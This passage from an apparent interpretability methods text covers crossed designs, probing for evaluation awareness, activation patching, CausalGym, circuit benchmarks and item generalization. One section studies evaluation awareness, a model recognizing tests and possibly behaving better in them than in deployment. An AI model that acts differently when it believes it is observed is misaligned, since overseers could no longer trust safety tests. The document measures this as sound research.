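A crossed design, also called a factorial design, tests every combination of its variables so that their effects can be separated. For example, an ordinary sentence, its scrambled version, a Jabberwocky sentence and its scrambled version cross the familiarity of the words with their order. To help determine whether the unit discussed earlier responds to weapons or to crime, a researcher could compare crime reports with and without weapons, and catalogue entries with and without weapons.

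### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher is looking for a unit that registers whether the model is in a test, and compares exam questions with messages that people send to a chatbot. The unit's average activation is 9 on the exam questions and 1 on the messages, so it looks like a "test" unit. But exam questions also have a recognizable format, such as a question followed by four lettered options. To separate the two, the researcher adds ordinary requests in exam format and test questions in casual wording:

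| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | A = 9 | B = 8 |
| Casual format | C = 2 | D = 1 |

The main effect of a variable is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the other variable. The interaction is how much the effect of one variable depends on the other:

**context effect = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2**

**format effect = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2**

**interaction = (A − B) − (C − D)**

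In this invented example, the context effect is 1, the format effect is 7 and the interaction is 0, so the supposed test unit responds mostly to format.

The original comparison, A − D, always equals the sum of the two main effects, here 1 + 7. With only those two cells, the researcher couldn't tell this unit from one with a context effect of 7 and a format effect of 1, however many texts each cell contained. Adding the other two cells gives a second comparison, C − B, which equals the context effect minus the format effect, so the researcher can calculate each effect separately.

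Main effects can mislead when there is a large interaction. If A were 9 and the other three cells were 1, both main effects would be 4, suggesting a unit that responds moderately to tests and moderately to exam format. In fact it would respond only to the combination, and the interaction would be 8. (Houghton and colleagues divide the interaction among the four cells, so their measure would give 2.)

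Interactions are also harder to estimate than main effects. With n texts per cell and a standard deviation of s within cells, the standard error is s/√n for a main effect and 2s/√n for the interaction, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many texts as detecting a main effect of the same size. A small interaction may depend on the scale of measurement. For example, cell means of 4, 2, 2 and 1 have an interaction of 1, but their logarithms have none.

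### Evaluation awareness in four cells

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognizes safety tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use ("deployment"). Researchers have looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, which compares A with D.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the other two cells, deployment prompts in benchmark format and casual evaluation prompts, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The deployment prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as exam questions to produce the deployment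 prompts in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew equally many messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts on each side. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token. The table shows how many prompts each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24:

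| Cell | Source | Probe trained on A and D | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| B. Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| C. Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| D. Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the usual probe, the main effect of format is 97 percentage points and the main effect of context is 2. Other layers gave almost the same result. When DeepSeek rewrote the ShareGPT messages formally without the exam layout, the probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation", so it was not detecting a formal tone. This is strong evidence that a probe trained on A and D can succeed by detecting the layout of a benchmark question.

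Training on all four cells nearly reverses the sizes of the two effects, to 96 points for context and 3 for format. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn evaluation context once format no longer predicts the label.

### Context or source?

The second conclusion is much less secure, because context still varies with the source. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation cell does. A probe could classify all four cells correctly by detecting ShareGPT's topics, or the typical content of the other datasets, without detecting anything about tests. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random fifth of the prompts, which came from the same sources as the rest, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it detects the context or the source.

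Length is also a possible shortcut, because the matching covered only A and D. The rewritten messages in B are somewhat longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines in C are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, so the evaluation prompts are shorter within each format.

Splitting the data further by source would be more informative. With several datasets for each cell, a researcher could train the probe on some and test it on the others. The probe should still work on the new datasets if it had learned context, but do much worse if it had learned to recognize the training datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) made this comparison for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and the same Llama model. With a random split, the probe ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when the test prompts came from a dataset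 it had never seen. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

A researcher could also run an easier check on the four existing cells by training a probe to separate A and D from B and C, a grouping that has no useful meaning. If activations were simply the sum of a context part and a format part, the averages of the four cells would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If a probe succeeded, that would suggest that each cell had a distinct activation pattern, and that a probe could sort the cells into almost any groups.

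Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models' safety. Both probes classified every prompt as "deployment". If "evaluation" means that a prompt comes from a test, the second probe misclassified all 920. If it means that the text looks like a test, the probe may have classified these prompts correctly, but its "evaluation" label for every MuTual line is then hard to justify, because nothing in the opening line of a conversation suggests a test.

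The definition also matters for the first probe. A multiple-choice question with four options looks like a test no matter where the idea for it came from, so "evaluation" is a reasonable guess for the rewritten messages. When classifying a model's reasoning, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes the inference that a question resembles an exam or benchmark item from the inference that someone may be testing the model.

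In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test with new sources. They trained probes for ten Gemma models on a separate set of paired prompts and applied them to Devbunova's four cells. In each model's best layer, the probe ranked an evaluation prompt above a deployment prompt 63% to 75% of the time (chance is 50%). But they chose each best layer using these same results, and the average over all layers and models was only about 51%. Asking models directly worked no better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64% on ordinary transcripts but 49% on the four cells.

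A better design would use the same tasks in both contexts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on four other datasets. The prompts in each pair shared a task and differed only in framing. One was worded as a request for help, and the other referred to a benchmark or test. Writing each of these prompts in both formats would put every task in all four combinations of context and format, so neither topic nor source could explain a context effect. The probe could still respond to words such as "test", so the design would also need several framings.

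Researchers studying AI agents can cross the task with the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, includes three of the four combinations, which are test tasks in a test environment, real tasks in a test environment and real tasks in a real environment. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the task, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the environment. The interaction between task and environment can't be estimated without the fourth combination, test tasks in a real environment.

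Results for one 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for larger ones. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those from models with around 12 billion or more. However, a model's stated reasons may differ from what influenced it.

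### Features with a large interaction

The same cells can show what individual units follow. Nayan and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 3 1B that were more active on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. These are the average activations for three of them, with the effects calculated from the formulas above:

| | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
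| A. Evaluation, benchmark format | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| B. Deployment, benchmark format | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| C. Evaluation, casual format | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| D. Deployment, casual format | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| **Context effect** | 3.4 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| **Format effect** | −12.6 | −27.1 | 6.5 |
| **Interaction** | −3.6 | −31.9 | 11.6 |

Feature 134 mostly follows format and is more active on casual text. Feature 547 is more active on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts, but only in casual text. When DeepSeek rewrote the casual deployment prompts in a formal tone to make a fifth set, the feature's average activation rose from 13.8 to 46.6, slightly above its value for the casual evaluation prompts. It therefore probably responds to something about the wording that the MuTual lines and the formal rewrites share, perhaps complete sentences with normal punctuation, rather than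 to evaluation. After looking at individual prompts, Nayan and colleagues describe it as responding to question-and-answer layout, which is hard to reconcile with its near-zero averages in both benchmark cells.

Feature 15800 is active mainly on genuine benchmark questions. The words most closely associated with it include "Statements" and the Spanish "enunciado", so it may respond to a way of phrasing exam questions that DeepSeek's rewrites didn't reproduce.

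### Stimuli written by language models

Researchers rarely find natural texts for all four cells, so they increasingly have language models write the missing ones. In Devbunova's study, DeepSeek sorted the ShareGPT messages by whether they suited one of the three benchmarks, then rewrote those that did. For multiple-choice questions, it was instructed to give exactly four options, keep the original task, and leave out explanations and any sign of the correct answer.

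Some of the rewrites contained answers anyway, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field. With these included, the usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to between 94% and 95%. The answers probably lowered the figure because the probe used only the last token, and a genuine benchmark question ends before the answer. Without the cleanup, the study would have found a considerably weaker effect of format, and the result would not have revealed the problem.

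Other traces of the rewriting may remain. Only one of the four cells contains text by DeepSeek, so the second probe could have learned to associate DeepSeek's style with deployment. Because of the sorting step, the messages in B are also a selection of those in D, probably with more factual questions and fewer requests for things like cover letters. Comparing only messages that appear in both versions would remove this difference.

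Researchers can check for such problems in several ways:

- Search the texts for leftover answers, headings and comments by the writing model, and compare how the texts in each cell end.
- Train a classifier to identify the cell from simple counts such as length and punctuation, without using the model under study. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation alone were enough to nearly pass a standard test for probes that detect malicious instructions.
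- Have the same model rewrite the texts in every cell, including those that already have the right format, so that its style is equally present in all of them.
- Repeat the experiment with texts by a different model.
- Ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment to judge each text on both variables.

The last of these is a manipulation check, which psychologists use to check that their materials have the intended effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such checks for generated stimuli, along with expert review and a trial with the intended participants. Fluent stimuli can still be poor, and quality can vary by language. In *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, people rated AI-written English materials at least as highly as those by experienced researchers, but rated the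 Arabic ones lower. Human judges could also easily miss a difference in the last token that determines a probe's answer, so their ratings can't replace the automatic checks.

### The most salient property

Some methods look for a direction without any labels, so what they find depends even more on the choice of texts than it does for a probe. Researchers developed them to get true answers from models on questions that people can't answer reliably. One of them, contrast-consistent search, presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that minimizes

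**[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²**

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions. The first term is small when they add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that one version clearly has and the other clearly lacks, such as being left-wing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this and related methods on texts where truth and another property varied independently. If truth and political leaning were correlated in the texts, a method that detected political leaning could score well on truth. Similarly, a unit that responds to crime reports can be wrongly described as responding to weapons.

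In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When they added a line in which a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, picked at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution instead lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

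The effect was stronger for political statements. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Nearly all the methods' answers still did when the question was whether the statement was factually correct. The exceptions were methods that combined many of the directions along which the activations varied most. Even a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, had the same problem. Similarly, most methods detected whether a comment was toxic when the question was whether it was sexually explicit.

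Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever property is most salient to the model. This fits the results, but they judge salience by which property the methods find, so the explanation is partly circular. Measuring beforehand how much of the variation in activations each property accounts for would make it testable. In another experiment, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, and contrast-consistent search separated the texts by dataset instead of by truth. Devbunova's second probe may also have separated texts by dataset, with the help of labels.

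### Languages and numbers in 17 models

Crossing is just as useful when researchers alter a model and measure what it can still do. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) asked whether models have separate neurons for Chinese and English. They tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each language, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, set the top ones to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in both languages. This 2 by 2 design crossed the language whose neurons they disabled with the language of the test sentences.

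Chinese selectivity is how much more the loss of the Chinese neurons harms Chinese than English. English selectivity is how much more the loss of the English neurons harms English than Chinese. Their sum is the interaction:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Interaction significantly above zero | 17 of 17 |
| Chinese selectivity significantly above zero | 17 of 17 |
| English selectivity significantly above zero | 5 of 17 |

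The interaction can be positive even if one half of the pattern is reversed. In Llama-3.1-70B, Chinese selectivity was 8.8 and English selectivity was −4.2, so disabling the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English. The interaction, which is the sum of the two, was still 4.6. The reversal may have occurred because Chinese is more fragile in this model, so any damage harms it more. That would raise Chinese selectivity and lower English selectivity by the same amount, and cancel out in the interaction. If both sets of neurons had equally large language-specific effects, each effect would be 2.3 and the extra fragility of Chinese would be 6.5.

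The claims about each language also depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. When they ranked neurons in nine of the models by how differently the neurons responded to the two languages, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven models. Wu and colleagues therefore accept only the weaker claim that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other. Each result is based on 12 test sentences per language, so a larger set might change the results for individual models.

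They also crossed numbers with format by writing 1 to 40 as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). A neuron should respond similarly to both if it represents quantity, but not if it only recognizes digits. They studied neurons that were most active for numbers of a certain size and compared each neuron's responses in the two formats. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, so these neurons seem to represent more than the digits. But randomly chosen neurons in these models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so the evidence is weaker than it would be against a baseline of zero.

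## Evidence from paired prompts in causal interventions

Disabling a unit can show whether the model needs it, but not which information it carries. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the unit's activation with the one it has on a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. What they can learn depends on how the two prompts differ.

### Restoring and disrupting a behavior

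A language model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". If Mary does the giving instead, the right answer is "John". To find the units that carry the relevant information, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record its prediction.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace one unit's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the model continue from there.
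4. Measure how far this moves the prediction from "John" back toward "Mary".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other units, such as each attention head in turn.

This version, often called denoising, is used to find units that can restore the original behavior. The reverse version, often called noising, copies activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original one to find units that disrupt the behavior.

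The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference (LD) here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". To compare different prompts, researchers put it on a common scale:

**R = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered)**

R is 1 if the patched run behaves like the run on the original prompt and 0 if it behaves like the run on the altered one. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If restoring a head's original activation in the altered run raises the difference from −3 to 0, then R = (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. If copying the same head's altered activation into the original run lowers the difference from 3 to 1.5, then R = (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75, so the disruption removed a quarter of the behavior.

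The two directions can give different answers because they test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two units, A and B, that feed into a third:

| What the third unit needs | Restoring A alone | Disrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | no effect | breaks the behavior |
| Either A or B | restores the behavior | no effect |

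Restoring a unit therefore tests whether it is sufficient, and disrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails, similar to the case in the second row. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disrupting the first head would show less than a third of its normal contribution.

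A unit can also be sufficient only because of the units before it. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone fails if the altered prompt also lacks "Peace".

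An R of 0.5 could mean either that the patch restored half of the preference for "Mary" or that it damaged the model so badly that it no longer preferred either name. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of the two names separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a different problem with probabilities in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right answer's score. On the altered prompts, the right answer already had an average probability of only 0.03, so these heads could hardly lower it further. Measuring probability revealed only one of the heads, while measuring logit difference revealed both.

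### The choice of the second prompt

Patching can reveal only units whose activations differ between the two prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" to find units that encode the landmark, or from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find units that encode the language. Neither pair would reveal a unit that encodes that the sentence is about a location, because both prompts in each pair are about a location.

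Patching doesn't remove confounds from a pair of prompts. Suppose that copying an activation from a sentence about hiding a knife into one about hiding a spoon makes the model more likely to mention the police. This shows that the model uses something that differs between the two sentences, but it could be the threatening tone rather than the weapon.

For the sentence about John and Mary, Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations that test different properties. The table gives the two names at the start and then the giver:

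| Names | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (original) | Mary | |
| John and Alice … John | Alice | The identity of a name |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The recipient's identity, but not their position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The recipient's identity and position together |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | Everything that depends on the names |

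In the original prompt, the recipient is Mary, who is named second. The fourth row changes both the recipient's name and its position, so a unit found with it might encode either "the recipient is Mary" or "the recipient is the second person named". The third row changes the name but keeps it second.

The prompt "Mary and John … John" changes only the recipient's position, and would complete a crossed design of identity and position. The right answer is "Mary" in both this prompt and the original, so the denominator of R is close to zero and the formula is useless. But the model's prediction is still informative when a researcher copies a unit's activation from this prompt into a run on the original. The answer should stay "Mary" if the unit carries the recipient's name, but shift toward "John", the first person named in the original, if it carries the recipient's position.

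How researchers alter the prompt strongly affects which units they find. GPT-2 small has three main "name mover" heads, which attend to the recipient's name and copy it into the prediction. When Zhang and Nanda changed the giver to Mary, as in the fourth row, patching missed most of these heads. Almost every version of patching found all three when they instead replaced both names at the start with random ones and kept the giver the same.

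Random names can also make the task easier than it looks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the altered prompt swaps one name for a random one, the model only has to rank the right name above one that isn't in the original prompt. A unit that only promotes names already mentioned could produce this ranking without distinguishing the giver from the recipient.

### Replacing words or adding noise

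Some early studies did not use a second prompt. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the important words, then looked for activations that restored the right answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in similar words that had the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The noise in their comparison had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

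The first experiment used 145 pairs of prompts about facts to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls them. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLP activations at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model stores or retrieves facts. With replaced words, the peak was hardly visible. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

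The methods also gave different results for the heads involved in sentences like the one about John and Mary. When effects were measured by probability, replacing the giver's name found one of the three name movers and neither of two heads that detect repeated names. Adding noise to the name found no name movers and one of the two heads that detect repeated names. The noise results also suggested that another head, which normally helps the model detect the repetition, makes the model's predictions worse.

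The likely reason is that noise puts the model in a state that no text would produce. On 500 original prompts, the name movers gave the recipient's name 58% of their attention on average. Changing the giver's name reversed the roles of the two names, and the heads behaved normally for the new roles. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that largely determine the name movers' output. This fully recovered the logit difference after a name change (R = 1.04), but only half of it after noise (R = 0.49).

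Noise therefore adds a confound, because it removes the name but also introduces an embedding unlike any real word's. A unit may then seem important because it repairs the resulting damage. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak at layer 16 is an illusion, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise did. They recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement words exist.

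### CausalGym

Psycholinguists already had many carefully matched sentences that could serve as pairs. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used them to compare methods for finding directions in a model. They started from SyntaxGym, a collection of test suites in which each item comes in several versions that differ in one grammatical feature. In one suite, the versions cross the number of the subject with the number of the verb:

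| Subject | Singular verb | Plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The author near the senators **is** good. | *The author near the senators **are** good. |
| Plural | *The authors near the senator **is** good. | The authors near the senator **are** good. |

The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. A pair from the same row would be useless for patching because the text before the verb is identical, so copying activations from one sentence to the other would change nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore kept the grammatical versions, cut them off before the verb and held the other noun constant. This gave pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "is" and "are" respectively.

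Each suite had fewer than 50 items, too few to fit directions and test them on new sentences. The researchers turned the items into templates, removed options that produced doubtful sentences, and recombined the remaining parts. This gave 29 tasks, each with 400 pairs for fitting a direction and 100 others for testing it.

Instead of replacing a whole activation, they replaced only its component along one direction. If *b* is the activation on the first prompt, *s* the activation on the second and *d* a direction of length 1, the new activation is

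**b + (s·d − b·d) d**

Here *s·d* is the second prompt's activation along *d*. The components orthogonal to *d* stay the same. If *d* encodes only the subject's number, the model should now predict "are" after "The author near the senators".

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. If "is" was four times as probable as "are" before the intervention and "are" is four times as probable as "is" afterward, the odds have changed by a factor of 16, and the score is 2.8. For each layer, the researchers took the score at the part of the sentence where patching worked best, then averaged these scores over the layers.

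They tested seven methods on nine Pythia models. These are the results for the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Score | Score after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains it to change the prediction when patched | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Separates the two kinds of prompt | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Joins the two average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
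| k-means | Joins the centers of two clusters, without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | Follows the largest variation, without labels | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Adjusts the difference in means for correlations | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS looks far better than the rest in the third column, but it is the only method that learns from the model's output. It might find a direction that pushes the output around, whether or not the model normally uses it. To check this, Arora and colleagues gave each method a control task with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". No model would have learned this rule. They subtracted the effect on the control task, which gives the last column. (The result can exceed the original score because the effect on the arbitrary words is sometimes negative.)

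DAS lost most of its advantage. It stayed slightly ahead of the linear probe in the three smallest models and fell behind it in the six larger ones. DAS also found effects in an untrained model. Well-matched pairs are therefore not enough, because a sufficiently flexible method can find a direction that works on them for the wrong reason.

The pairs can also show how information moves through a sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs a word like "some". In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the effect of patching moved from "No" to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. Early in training, the model passed the information directly from the first word to the last, and it added the intermediate steps later. DAS and the probe largely agreed on which positions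 mattered most in each layer, which makes the result for the trained model more credible.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

CausalGym covers English grammar, one family of models and single directions. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues extends the comparison to arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science, and to models of up to 8 billion parameters. It has one track for methods that find directions or other features, and another for methods that find circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together perform a task.

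Every prompt comes with fixed partners, so that all methods are compared on the same pairs. Some of the multiple-choice partners change the letters in front of the options, and others change their order. If only the letters change, the right answer keeps its place but has a new letter, so patching traces the letter. Changing the order also changes the answer's place. Comparing the two kinds of partner helps separate units that track where the answer is from units that produce its letter. For the task with two names, a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which penalizes methods whose results depend on particular words.

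DAS did best at finding features, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in the activations. However, the comparison covers only the variables in these tasks, and DAS has the advantage of training on the pairs.

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the partner prompt. If the circuit contains everything the task requires, the model should still favor the right answer as strongly as before. The score is the average gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's across circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

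*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. One method estimates how much each connection matters by comparing its activation on the prompt with a substitute, either its activation on the partner prompt or its average activation over many prompts. Using the partner gave a better score in all 11 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 small on the task with two names, the score was 0.03 with the partner and 0.29 with the average (lower is better).

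However, the test also uses activations from the partners, which favors circuits found the same way. The benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right connections. On that model, using the average scored slightly higher than using the partner (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Paired prompts clearly help find circuits that behave well under the same kind of patching, but one small model is not enough to tell whether they find the true circuit more often.

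### Aligning tokens and changing answers

Patching usually copies an activation to the same position in the other prompt, so the positions have to match. If "Persephone" splits into three tokens and replaces "Mary", every later word moves by two positions, and the researcher may copy the activation for a name fragment to the position of "went". CausalGym avoids this by matching each part of the sentence at its last token. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, normally drops pairs with different numbers of tokens, but it can also add neutral tokens to the altered prompt.

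Dropping pairs is safer than comparing the wrong words, but it can bias the materials. Rare names often split into several tokens, so the remaining pairs will mostly contain common names. Padding keeps the rare names but adds words to only one prompt in the pair.

CircuitKIT can also write the second prompt automatically, with two kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Replace a name or place; replace another content word; reverse who does what to whom | Finding a circuit |
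| Keeps the answer | Paraphrase the prompt; add an irrelevant sentence | Testing whether the circuit still works |

If an edit to a prompt doesn't change the answer, there is no difference in output to explain. The calculation would still produce numbers if a researcher mistakenly used paraphrases to find a circuit, so the software tries to detect such pairs and warn the user. It also checks beforehand whether the model usually answers correctly, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the two prompts produce a clear difference in logits.

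In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used more tightly controlled pairs to study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers. In one pair, the model has to name the larger of 99 and 61, and then the larger of 12 and 61. Only the first number changes, which makes the second number the larger one. The model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so all two-digit prompts have 36 tokens, with the numbers in the same positions. The two numbers in each prompt begin with different digits, so the first digit of the answer shows which number the model chose.

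The researchers found a direction in layer 13 that carries the size of the first number. When they copied its value from the prompt with 99 into the prompt with 12, the model answered 12. The model had evidently treated the first number as the larger one, then read that number from the prompt. In 94% of new pairs, the first digit of the answer matched this prediction. A researcher who checked only whether the model said 99 would have concluded that the patch had failed.

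Copying the whole activation had a side effect. When the second number was 70 in one prompt and 33 in the other, the patched model answered 30. It had chosen the second number, but its answer combined the first digit of 33 with the second digit of 70, presumably because the patch at the last digit's position also copied the digit itself.

These pairs still have a confound, because changing the number always changes which number is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues trained a direction to carry the size of the second number, it partly encoded which number was larger instead. They replaced it with the direction along which the activations varied most, which followed the number's size better. They also note that most of their interventions show that a direction is sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs it.

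### Narrow and varied pairs

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploratory work. If two prompts differ only in the giver's name, and swapping a unit's activation between them changes the answer, that unit must encode information that depends on the name. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend pairs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Researchers then replace the activations of all the units outside the circuit at once. If the circuit is complete, the behavior should remain.

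Results from one template can miss units that other sentences need. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using pairs that differed only in the number of the subject. They used four sentence structures:

- **Simple:** "The parents"
- **After a prepositional phrase:** "The secretaries near the cars"
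- **After a relative clause:** "The athlete that the managers like"
- **Inside a relative clause:** "The athlete that the managers"

The circuits for the second and third structures overlapped considerably. Both models have features that detect where a phrase or clause ends, and they use these to bring the subject's number to the verb. These circuits overlapped less with those for the other two structures, where no phrase separates the verb from its subject. A researcher who tested only prompts like "The parents" would probably have missed the features for phrase endings.

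A circuit can also depend on the particular words in the prompts. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on sentences with new words, but left out the first third of each circuit because features in early layers tend to respond to specific words. Their scores therefore show that the later parts of the circuits generalize to new words, but the early parts may differ for each noun.

Varied pairs have the opposite weakness, since averaging over them can hide a consistent effect. Suppose a head always raises the score of the first person named. It raises the score of the right answer when the recipient comes first and lowers it when the recipient comes second, so its average effect in a balanced set is close to zero. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team left out connections whose estimated effects were positive on some samples and negative on others. Together with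 two other changes, this often gave circuits that behaved more like the full model, but it could also discard a head like the one described above. Averaging separately for each position of the recipient would reveal the head, because its effect would be positive in one group and negative in the other.

CircuitKIT measures generality by finding a circuit on one task, such as sentences with two names, and testing it on a related one, such as longer passages with the same structure. One of its scores divides the circuit's performance on the new task by its performance on the old one. If a circuit recovers 80% of the behavior on the first task and 40% on the second, the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio could mean that the model solves the second task differently, or that the original pairs never varied something that both tasks depend on. If the recipient's name always came second, the search could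 have missed the units that track position, even though the model uses them in both tasks. Repeating the search with pairs that vary the order of the names would help distinguish the two explanations.

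## From the stimuli tested to language in general

A researcher who finds that a unit responds to "gun", "knife" and 18 other weapon words usually wants to conclude that it responds to weapons, including those not on the list. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were drawing such conclusions without the statistics to support them. Their tests checked whether a result would hold for other people, but not for other words. He called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

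Statisticians call a variable a fixed factor if researchers care only about the levels they tested, and a random factor if those levels are a sample from a larger population. Experimenters had long treated participants as a random factor, and Clark argued that words and sentences are usually a sample too. Nobody can test every noun, for example. The days of the week are an exception, because a researcher who tests all seven has no other days to generalize to.

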